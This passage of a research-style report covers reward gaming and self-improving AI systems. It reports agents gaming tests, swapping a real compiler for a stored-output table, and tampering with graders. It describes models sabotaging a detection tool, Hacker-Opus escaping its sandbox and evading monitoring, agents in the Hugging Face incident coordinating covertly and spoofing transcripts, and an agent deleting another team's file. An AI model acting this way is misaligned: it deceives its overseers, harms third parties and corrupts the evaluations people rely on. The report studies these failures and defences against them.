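None of the remedies removed the collapse. CARE acts only after a campaign has ended, so it could not intervene in time. With plain REINFORCE, the collapse began on average at about step 17 of 20, and 78 percent of the fall from peak to final accuracy came in a single step. Early stopping sets the length of each campaign based on when the previous one peaked, but the next peak may come earlier.

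GRPO helped more of each campaign's gains carry over to the next, but did little to prevent losses within a campaign. Accuracy fell by an average of 16.5 points from its peak, compared with 17.6 under REINFORCE. Noise may account for part of both drops, because the highest of 20 noisy scores will usually be above the last one.

Combining GRPO with early stopping improved two of three runs by 2.7 and 3.7 points. The third run held at 33 to 34 percent in its eighth and ninth campaigns. In the tenth, it peaked at 35 percent and ended at zero.

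A model that has fallen to zero is unlikely to recover through the same training, because it produces no successful answers to reinforce. Saving earlier versions limits the loss. When Lin resumed training for 20 steps from the model saved at step 50 of the long run, it ended at 81 percent, while the model saved at step 150 ended at zero.

### What hidden tests catch

Hidden tests can expose a program that only appears to work, though they cannot prevent this kind of collapse. In the main *SpecBench* experiments, agents built 30 complete systems, from a small data parser to an operating system. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and the hidden tests checked combinations of features that the written specification already required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering results separately, while a hidden test might use all three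 in one query.

One agent was asked to write a compiler, which translates programs written in the language C into a form that a computer can run. It instead stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table, a large version of the lookup program in the median example. The table passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the search had produced a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. Selecting on the hidden tests would have favoured the real compiler.

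Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, a system's features worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden scores therefore measures incomplete work as well as gaming. Severe gaps were more common in larger systems, and longer searches did not reliably close them.

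Making the visible tests more varied had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 to 9 points, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points. It barely changed on several other tasks. They concluded that richer tests help when an agent can do the work but lacks feedback on it, and can backfire when the combinations are too hard for the agent.

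More tests of the same kind may also miss a whole category of faults. A C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision passed an established suite of more than 900 test programs. On *SpecBench*, the compiler passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests but only 83.3 percent of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject. The suite used in its development checked only that valid programs ran correctly.

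On smaller problems, hidden tests may add less. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents programming problems in an environment that made cheating easy. It compared three ways of detecting the cheating: hidden tests, a model judge and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly. However, the experiment did not train the agents to satisfy the judge. In Zhou's experiments, a judge accepted far more wrong answers after a model had trained on the judge's verdicts.

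A loop can also use hidden scores to choose which changes to keep, as AIDE² did. During its main run, gaming fell to 32 percent of the kernel cases, below the hand-built agent's 39 percent. Srikanth and colleagues did not report a matching run that selected on public scores, so it is unclear whether hidden scoring caused the fall. The final agent also added a reminder to its own prompts that private data would determine the score, along with an instruction to prefer general solutions, and these additions may have reduced gaming.

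### Protecting the grader

Hidden tests lose their value if an agent can read them or change how they are scored. In *Countdown-Code*, a model can either solve a mathematical problem or alter the program that tests its solution. The environment records test passes and correct solutions separately, so researchers can measure gaming accurately. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary, cheating in 1 percent of the fine-tuning examples was enough to cause severe gaming during later reinforcement learning.

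*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measures tampering with the evaluator separately from access to the test data. The two need separate protections, because an agent that cannot see the answers may still be able to rewrite the scoring program. Strict locking of the workspace reduced cheating in the paper's experiments but required more computation.

Even a hidden grader may not be fully isolated. One of AIDE²'s private scoring scripts had a fault that made it crash on every test case if a single case failed. The final research agent included a helpful patch that prevented this. But the patch shows that an agent's code could affect how the private evaluation ran, and a harmful change might have done so in the same way.

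Designers can search for such weaknesses before they use a grader in a loop. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), one agent tries to raise its score by any means, and another repairs the weaknesses the first exposes. For KernelBench, the attacker is told how the evaluation measures speed and asked to consider what determines the measured time. The repairs made exploits much less successful, although some still worked on another benchmark. A stronger attacker or a longer run may find weaknesses the first attacker missed.

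## Why does it matter whether a gain is real?

Neither judges nor tests reliably prevent gaming in a self-improvement loop. A false gain does more harm than wasting a round, because later rounds build on it, gaming can spread to the model's other behaviour, and companies and governments now base decisions on measured gains.

### Later rounds inherit false gains

If a gain comes from gaming the evaluation, later rounds train on the gamed outputs or build on the gamed programs. In the *Countdown-Code* experiments, even a small share of cheating examples led to severe gaming later.

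A false gain also makes it harder for the loop to accept real ones. Suppose a system's score and true quality are both 50, and a trick raises only the score, to 58. If a later change improves quality by 5 points but rules out the trick, the new version scores 55, and a loop that keeps only new best scores rejects it. In *SpecBench*, a table of stored outputs scored 97 percent on the visible tests, while the real compiler scored 53 percent. A search that accepts only higher scores could return to the real compiler only by raising its score above 97 percent in a single step. An archive of lower-scoring versions, like the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine, lets the search resume from a version that doesn't use the trick.

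Models may also learn to game rewards from descriptions of gaming. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports preliminary work at Anthropic in which models were trained on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to game rewards but contained no examples of it. Some documents made the models game their rewards more often, and others made them do so less often. Published accounts of its predecessors' cheating could therefore influence a model even if a filter had removed every gamed output from its training data.

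Reward gaming does not necessarily increase from one generation to the next. In AIDE², the last research agent gamed its reward less often than the first. Researchers could test inheritance directly by adding a known false gain to one copy of a self-improvement loop, leaving it out of another, and comparing the two many rounds later. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much lasting damage results from accepting one false gain.

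### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) tested whether minor gaming can develop into something worse. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, starting with flattery, and then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model altered its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, although it had never been trained to do so. A comparison model that had not trained on the gameable tasks never altered its reward in 100,000 trials.

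A larger effect appeared in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), also from Anthropic. Misalignment here means pursuing aims that conflict with what developers or users want. The experiment had three stages:

1. The researchers taught a pretrained model about ways of cheating on programming tests, such as ending a test program early so that it reports success. The model learned these from specially written documents or from its prompt.
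2. They trained it by reinforcement on real coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet, choosing tasks that were open to such cheating.
3. They tested versions saved during training for other kinds of misconduct.

Once the model cheated successfully in more than 2 percent of attempts, its misconduct scores rose on all the tests. According to Anthropic's summary, *From shortcuts to sabotage* (2025), the model did two things it had not been trained to do. When researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward gaming, it deliberately weakened the tool in 12 percent of attempts. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims.

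The sabotage result matters for self-improvement because a model that helps build its successor may also write the successor's tests. The model in that result did worse work when its task was to catch cheating.

Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts hid part of the problem, because the model then behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that gaming the tests is acceptable, worked better. The model still gamed almost every task, but other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent. Strict instructions not to cheat increased that misconduct, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. A plausible explanation is that rewarding a model for cheating against instructions also teaches it to disregard instructions, while rewarding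 it for cheating with permission does not.

Anthropic already uses inoculation prompting to train Claude, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. The method protects the model's conduct but not the accuracy of the score, so a self-improvement loop that uses it can still promote programs that do not work.

The researchers made gaming more likely than usual by teaching the model the tricks and choosing tasks where those tricks worked. Their experiment shows that gaming can spread, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training.

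### A model trained to seek reward

In 2026, Anthropic researchers tested the same idea at a larger scale. They trained Hacker-Opus, a model the size of Claude Opus, on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew could be gamed. They thought a normal training run could plausibly look like this without the company's efforts to prevent and detect gaming.

After Hacker-Opus learned to game its tasks in training, it broke out of its restricted environment in simulated security tests and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack. Hacker-Opus was also willing to tamper with its own reward, gave dangerous advice to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to evade monitoring so that it could cheat.

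Hacker-Opus's misconduct was narrower than the 2025 model's. When a test had no clear grader and no way to earn a high reward through misconduct, Hacker-Opus appeared aligned. The researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the task at hand. This also made the problem harder to find, because standard tests of behaviour gave little indication that anything was wrong.

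### The Hugging Face incident

Something similar happened outside a simulation in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings.

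About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated through an unsanctioned message board. Some 700 of them took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote that within four hours they had found a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days on ways to make the scorer accept it, including attempts to tamper with logs.

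The investigators also found that 7 percent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. Researchers often use transcripts to tell real successes from gamed ones, so an audit that relies on spoofed transcripts can be wrong along with the score.

Hacker-Opus also attacked outside systems when the Anthropic researchers gave it a simulation based on this incident. The researchers tentatively concluded that gaming during training plausibly contributed to recent incidents of this kind. Their experiment shows that such training can produce the behaviour, but not that it did so in OpenAI's agents.

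A milder reading is that agents like these are too persistent. Training rewards them for continuing when an approach fails, which often solves hard problems, but they fail to notice when continuing means crossing a boundary. This would explain the conduct without a separate desire for reward. Hacker-Opus's lack of self-preservation is compatible with this reading.

METR (2025) examined the written reasoning of models that had gamed its tests and concluded that they knew users did not want this and did it anyway. This counts against the most innocent explanation, that the models did not realize they were cheating. It does not show whether they were too persistent or had learned to seek reward, because an over-persistent agent might also know that it was breaking a rule. Over-persistent agents should overstep in pursuit of any difficult goal, while reward-seeking agents should overstep mainly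 where something is scoring them, as Hacker-Opus did. Under either explanation, the score from a gamed test is weak evidence of ability.

### How often do current agents cheat?

The security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for AI agents in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. Agents carry out ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, and the rate is the average share of runs in which they cheat. The table shows five of the 20 models tested.

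| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest cheating rates, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Rates also vary widely within one company, as Google's two models show. Training capable agents therefore does not inevitably make them cheat often.

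Gray Swan's definition is broader than reward gaming. Besides tampering with a scorer, it covers reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was using. This behavior fits a careless, over-persistent agent at least as well as it fits a reward seeker.

A model with a low rate on this test may be less safe inside a self-improvement loop. The tracker measures how a finished model behaves on everyday tasks, without a loop's selection for high scores. Most KernelBench runs ended in gaming under that selection. Even a model that rarely cheats will produce some gamed outputs over thousands of attempts, and the loop may select them.

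### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

AI companies now use estimates of how much AI speeds up their research to judge how close they are to recursive self-improvement. If gaming distorts those estimates, it can also distort the decisions based on them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. Performance varied by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed in 75 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

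METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure the effect on progress itself. METR's team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen staff and studied internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

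The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main figures:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
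| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. If the 80 percent applies to the increase of 0.9 times the old pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old one.

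Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives readers another reason to want the evidence as well as METR's conclusions.

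### Which way would gaming bias the estimates?

Gaming makes a model look more capable than it is, but it can make progress look either faster or slower. An acceleration estimate compares growth in two periods, so what matters is how much gaming adds to the score in each. The table gives hypothetical gains on a benchmark over two years, in points:

| Change in gaming | Year 1: real + gamed | Year 2: real + gamed | True ratio | Measured ratio |
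|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming begins in year 2 | 10 + 0 | 10 + 5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Gaming adds the same each year | 10 + 5 | 20 + 5 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Gaming stops adding points | 10 + 5 | 20 + 0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

A developer that learns to prevent gaming may therefore appear to slow down. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other companies. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. METR also noted that Anthropic's models are approaching the top of many benchmarks, which can hide real progress.

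OpenAI's completion rate has a similar weakness, because someone or something has to decide that a task is complete. Zhou's pass-rate formula applies here too. If t is the true rate, F is the share of failures that pass as complete, and every real success counts, then

measured rate = t + (1 − t)F

If the true rate had stayed at 23 percent while F, the share of failures that pass as successes, rose from 0 to 30 percent, the measured rate would have risen to 46 percent (0.23 + 0.77 × 0.30) without any real progress. If F had instead been 10 percent in both months, the true rates would be about 14 and 40 percent, so real progress would have been faster than reported. These values of F are invented, but they show why a completion rate needs an estimate of F and of whether it is changing.

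Measures of output are weaker still. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that AI coding agents had at least doubled researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagreed. The estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and would be too high if the new code were long-winded or faulty.

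Survey results depend on what respondents think they are measuring. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median gain in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubted a much larger claim based on an Anthropic survey, and asked what question staff had been given and how long they had spent answering it.

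When a company is near a safety threshold, a modest measurement bias in either direction can change the conclusion about whether it has crossed. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, where AI is a plausible cause. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, pointed out that Anthropic's private report was less certain. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that report. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interpreted METR's November findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

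### Is the loop closing?

Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement requires full autonomy, so faster research does not yet qualify. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw signs that this might change soon. OpenAI also described humans as still central to AI development.

The greater disagreement is about whether the acceleration will feed on itself. If AI doubles the pace of research once, progress continues at the new, steady pace. If each doubling of ability instead takes half as long as the one before, and the last took a year, then the next takes six months, the one after that three, and so on:

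½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 year

All further doublings would fit into a single year. No real process grows without limit, but this arithmetic is why Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found the prospect alarming and stressed that METR had seen no clear bottleneck. Sceptics can reply that a single rise in pace fits both patterns, and that tasks with clear answers may be the easiest part of research to speed up. A company's acceleration is also not a swap test, because its staff, data and methods changed along with its AI.

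### Proposals to slow the loop for testing

Several leaders of AI companies now want progress to wait for safety work. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Anthropic has proposed a way for competing companies and governments to slow down together and verify that each is doing so. It said it would join if its rivals verifiably slowed down.

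Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the most specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asked for laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to their own advantage.

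Such a wait could stop a false gain or bad behavior from passing straight into a successor, but only if the tests can find the problem in time. METR's assessment at Anthropic took eleven weeks, near the middle of the proposed range, and still left wide uncertainty.

The consequences of gaming in such a plan would also depend on the kind of test. A model that games a test of ability looks stronger than it is and may trigger an unnecessary wait, while one that games a test of safety looks safer than it is and may help build its successor when it should not.

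## What can check a self-improving system from outside?

A waiting period before building a successor helps only if there is a useful check to run during it. Zenil and colleagues note that language models have made it easy to propose changes, so progress is now limited by deciding which ones to keep. An outside check is one whose result the self-improvement loop can neither write nor alter. A system could run without human supervision and still submit every change to such a check, such as a proof checker or a laboratory experiment.

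### What each check guarantees

Chen, Wang and Qu rank the available checks in four levels, from the most reliable to the least:

| Check | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The formal statement is true | The statement may not say what its author meant |
| Execution | The program worked on the inputs it ran | Its behaviour on other inputs |
| Learned judge | The judge approves | The judge's mistakes, which training can exploit |
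| The model's own confidence | The model is sure, or agrees with itself | Anything the model is confidently wrong about |

They call the link between more reliable checks and stronger self-improvement "a qualitative pattern", not a measured law. The more reliable checks also cover fewer tasks. For example, nobody can write a formal proof that a letter is tactful.

Counts by Tan and colleagues give the pattern some support. Of 45 recent self-improving systems, 69 percent worked toward a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. In a separate count of 55 loops across 22 subjects, 53 relied on tests, exact answers, simulation or replication of a published result. Subjects with checks that took fewer resources had more loops, even after Tan and colleagues allowed for how well models already performed in each subject. However, these figures only show where researchers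 build loops and don't measure how much the loops improve.

### Proof before every change

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has the strictest check of all, because it may rewrite its code only after proving that the rewrite will pay. It starts with two programs, one that acts in the environment and one that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, its own code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility to maximise. The utility is typically the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life, T:

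u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]

The proof searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now gives a higher u than keeping the current code. When it finds both, the machine switches. The new program can replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher. Keeping the current code includes the option of searching longer and switching to something better later, so the proof also shows that waiting would not give a higher u.

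The machine must forgo every improvement it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it lacks time. A proof is feasible for a faster sorting routine, which returns the same output in fewer steps. For a neural network, the proof would have to derive future behaviour from billions of weights that nobody wrote to a specification. It would also need axioms about the people and tasks the network will encounter, and nobody knows how to write those. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observed that AI's recent successes came after research moved from logic to statistical learning.

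The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors therefore rely on benchmark tests instead of proofs. These tests cover only the tasks in the benchmark, not every situation the axioms describe, as a proof would.

### Proof checkers and exact evaluators in working loops

Proof is still practical for checking that a system's output is correct, rather than that a rewrite of the system is worthwhile. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A language model first translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical writing into Lean. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each one, and training reinforced the proofs that Lean accepted, which helped it solve harder problems later. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems. A geometry system solved a fourth, and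 together the two scored 28 out of 42 points, which is silver-medal standard.

Chen, Wang and Qu write that loops with formal verifiers can run indefinitely without accepting a false improvement. Strictly, the verifier only ensures that the loop never accepts a false proof, which doesn't guarantee that the prover is improving. A prover could fill its training data with valid proofs of trivial theorems, and only held-out problems would show whether it was getting better at hard ones.

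*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2024) describes FunSearch, another Google DeepMind system, which searches for programs instead of proofs. A language model writes new versions of a short function, an evaluator runs and scores each one, and the best become examples for the next prompt. One task was to build a large cap set, a collection of points in a grid with no three on a line. The evaluator counts the points and checks that no three are on a line, so an invalid set cannot pass. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496.

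AlphaEvolve extends the method to whole programs. Novikov and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method for that case, which dates from 1969. Algebra can confirm such a result exactly. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers. The researchers scored the rule in a simulator, and measurements after deployment confirmed that it recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity. According to *Veritas* (2026), scheduling rules found by AlphaEvolve now run in Google's production systems.

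One of AlphaEvolve's discoveries cut the training time of Gemini, the model AlphaEvolve uses, by 1 percent. This is a small example of recursive self-improvement with a reliable check. But someone had to write an evaluator before any of these searches could begin, and people can do that only when they can state precisely what they want.

### What the formal statement leaves out

A proof checker confirms only the statement it is given. Suppose a designer asks for a sorting program and requires a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because the designer forgot to say that the output must contain the same items as the input.

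Translation into a formal language introduces subtler errors. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 for natural numbers, because they cannot be negative. A theorem that uses subtraction may therefore be much easier to prove than the one its author had in mind, or may be false. Such errors did limited harm during AlphaProof's training, because a proof of the wrong statement is still a correct proof to learn from. For the olympiad, people translated the questions by hand, because a mistranslation would have meant solving a different problem.

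Lu gives the example of a function that should return an item from a list of three, or a default value if the requested position does not exist. One incomplete repair handles positions that are too high but not negative ones. It passes tests at positions 0, 2, 3 and 4, but at position −1 it returns the last item instead of the default. Checking all eight positions in the specification exposes the fault. But if the specification itself gave the wrong result for position −1, even this exhaustive check would approve a program that returned it.

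Expert review reduces these gaps but does not remove them. *Veritas* cites a benchmark of 500 programming tasks that experts had reviewed. A year after the review, 26 of the tasks still had tests that accepted wrong repairs.

A self-improvement loop can also carry a flaw in its tests into later systems. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on hyperagents, whose meta agents can edit any part of their program. Some benchmark tasks used websites with self-signed security certificates, which programs normally reject. A meta agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary held-out tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

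### Evaluators that change with the system

No exact evaluator exists for tasks such as writing research papers, and if the judge is fixed, a self-improving system can find the judge's weaknesses over time. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose judge improves along with it. The name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which says that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

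The search runs in stages called epochs:

1. One evaluator stays frozen throughout an epoch and scores all the agents that depend on it.
2. Meanwhile, the search develops rival evaluators and scores them on a fixed reference, such as olympiad proofs with grades from human experts.
3. At the end of the epoch, a rival takes over only if it beats the current evaluator on the reference. The comparison uses a cautious estimate that discounts scores based on few examples.
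4. The system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, so that it never compares marks from two different judges.

Iacob and colleagues prove a limit on how much a replacement can lose. If every estimate is within η of an evaluator's true score Q on the reference, then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

For example, if the estimates are accurate to 0.03, the new evaluator can be at most 0.06 worse than the old one. This guarantee applies only to the reference, not to proofs written by an agent that has spent an epoch learning to score well with the new evaluator.

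The experiment on proof writing shows why this matters. A panel of three graders, one of them produced by the Red Queen system, marked proofs from 0 to 7:

| Prover | Average, all three graders | Average without the system's own grader |
|---|---|---|
| Human-built baseline | 4.07 | 4.08 |
| Best from a search with a fixed evaluator | 3.73 | 3.60 |
| Best from the Red Queen search | 4.33 | 4.03 |

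The Red Queen prover leads only when its own system's grader is on the panel. If the three graders count equally, these averages imply that this grader gave the Red Queen prover about 4.9 and each of the other two provers about 4. Its scores may be biased towards the kind of proof that its prover learned to write. They may also reflect merit that the other graders' scores miss, since they matched human grades more closely. Human marks for the new proofs would help to settle this. The standard errors are about 0.4, so none of the differences is clear. The search that produced the Red Queen prover also used four times as many tokens as the fixed-evaluator search.

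The coding results are stronger evidence because they come from executable tests. On held-out tasks from DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, the best agent from the Red Queen search passed 82.1 percent, compared with 75.0 percent for the best agent from a search with fixed evaluation. A changing code reviewer helped guide the Red Queen search.

Iacob and colleagues also tried to correct bias in an evaluator of research papers. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. The Red Queen search therefore collected the AI-written papers that each replaced reviewer had accepted, and gave later reviewers credit for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates and matched 80 percent of the real decisions in the reference. The method assumes that the collected papers deserved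 rejection, but no human reviewer read them.

### Checks that a system writes for itself

A system that writes its own checks can lose track of its performance altogether if it has no fixed reference. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven models write programs to play five Atari video games. In each of ten rounds, the model could edit both its program and its tests for that program. The researchers separately measured the program's real performance under slightly different game conditions that the model never saw.

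All 35 combinations of model and game ended with a self-assigned score of at least 0.70 out of 1, but 15 of the final programs did worse than random play. Six of these were in Pong, where the lowest possible score is −21.0 and random play averages −20.7, so the shortfall is trivial. Others failed completely. For example, GPT-5.5's program for Seaquest, a submarine game, passed all its own tests but scored 0, compared with 68 for random play.

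This can happen without cheating, because a model that misunderstands a game can write the same misunderstanding into its program and its tests. In one run of Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, a program's score reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. The program got nearly full marks on its own tests throughout.

Making the self-written tests stricter did not reliably help. When Guo and colleagues allowed only edits that strengthened the tests, four of six models did worse at Breakout than with no restriction. They then added a hidden outside audit, which compared each new program with the current one and restored the old version if the new one did clearly worse. They told the model only whether its change was accepted. All six models improved, and one rose from 7.9 to 30.0 points. Revealing the audit's scores never raised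 the average and usually lowered it.

These runs did not all use the same number of proposals. In a smaller comparison with equal numbers, average final performance was 7.7 points without protection, 13.9 when the model's own tests were used to decide whether to keep the old version, and 15.4 with the outside audit. Much of the benefit therefore came from being able to keep an earlier program.

Guo and colleagues also give a mathematical limit on checks that use only evidence the agent can see. If α is the chance of rejecting a good change and β the chance of accepting a bad one, then

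α + β ≥ 1 − TV

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the evidence differs between good and bad changes. It is 0 if the evidence looks the same in both cases and 1 if the evidence is always enough to distinguish them. If TV is 0.2, the rates of accepting bad changes and rejecting good ones add up to at least 80 percent, so at least one of them is 40 percent or higher, however the agent weighs its evidence. An outside check helps only if it makes good and bad changes easier to distinguish.

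Self-written checks can also be too strict. In *VerifierBench* (2026), agents wrote programs to check solutions to tasks. Depending on the agent, these programs rejected 79 to 96 percent of invalid solutions but accepted only 21 to 70 percent of valid ones. In the cases the researchers examined, the programs checked for requirements that were not in the task. A loop that trained a model on such verdicts would discard many good solutions, and the model might learn just one way of doing each task.

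### Training a better judge

Developers can also train a judge to find mistakes it would otherwise miss. Known answers can teach it whether a solution is wrong, but not where the reasoning fails. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, use the fact that a model finds errors more easily when it can see a correct solution. They make one copy of a model the teacher and another the student, and only the teacher sees the correct solution. Training moves the student's verdicts and comments toward the teacher's. After training, the student judges solutions without seeing a correct one.

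They tested the student in a loop where one model solves a problem, the judge accepts the answer or explains what is wrong, and the first model tries again, for up to 20 rounds. With an untrained judge, the judge's scores rose from round to round while accuracy stalled. The table shows the percentage of science questions that an eight-billion-weight Qwen model answered correctly:

| Judge | Hard questions | Hardest questions |
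|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| Untrained | 11.4 | 2.1 |
| Trained | 42.4 | 21.0 |

The hardest questions were those the model had failed at every attempt when the researchers sorted them. The judge does not have to solve a problem first, whereas Zhou's remedy makes a judge commit to its own answer. It can also be smaller than the model it checks. On hard mathematics problems, a trained judge with four billion weights raised accuracy to 26.4 percent, nearly matching the 27.4 percent reached with an eight-billion-weight judge.

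Wu and Raghunathan also trained the problem-solving model inside this loop. Its first-attempt success rate on hard mathematics problems, with no judge present, rose from 36.7 to 47.7 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped helping. Most of this gain did not depend on the trained judge. First-attempt accuracy, averaged over hard and hardest problems, rose from 23.7 to 31.2 percent when the trained judge gave the comments during training, and to 29.8 percent when the model commented on its own work.

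The known answers determined the reward throughout, and the judge only gave advice, so the solver gained nothing by fooling the judge if its answer was wrong. The experiment does not show whether the trained judge would remain reliable if a model were rewarded for the judge's approval, as in the setup where Zhou's judges failed.

### What a system can prove about its successor

A recursive system must eventually decide whether to trust a successor that may be more capable than itself. If the successor will act on its own proofs, a result in logic called the Löbian obstacle makes that trust hard to justify. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that includes arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only if it can already prove P. A system that could prove this implication for every P could therefore prove every statement, including false ones.

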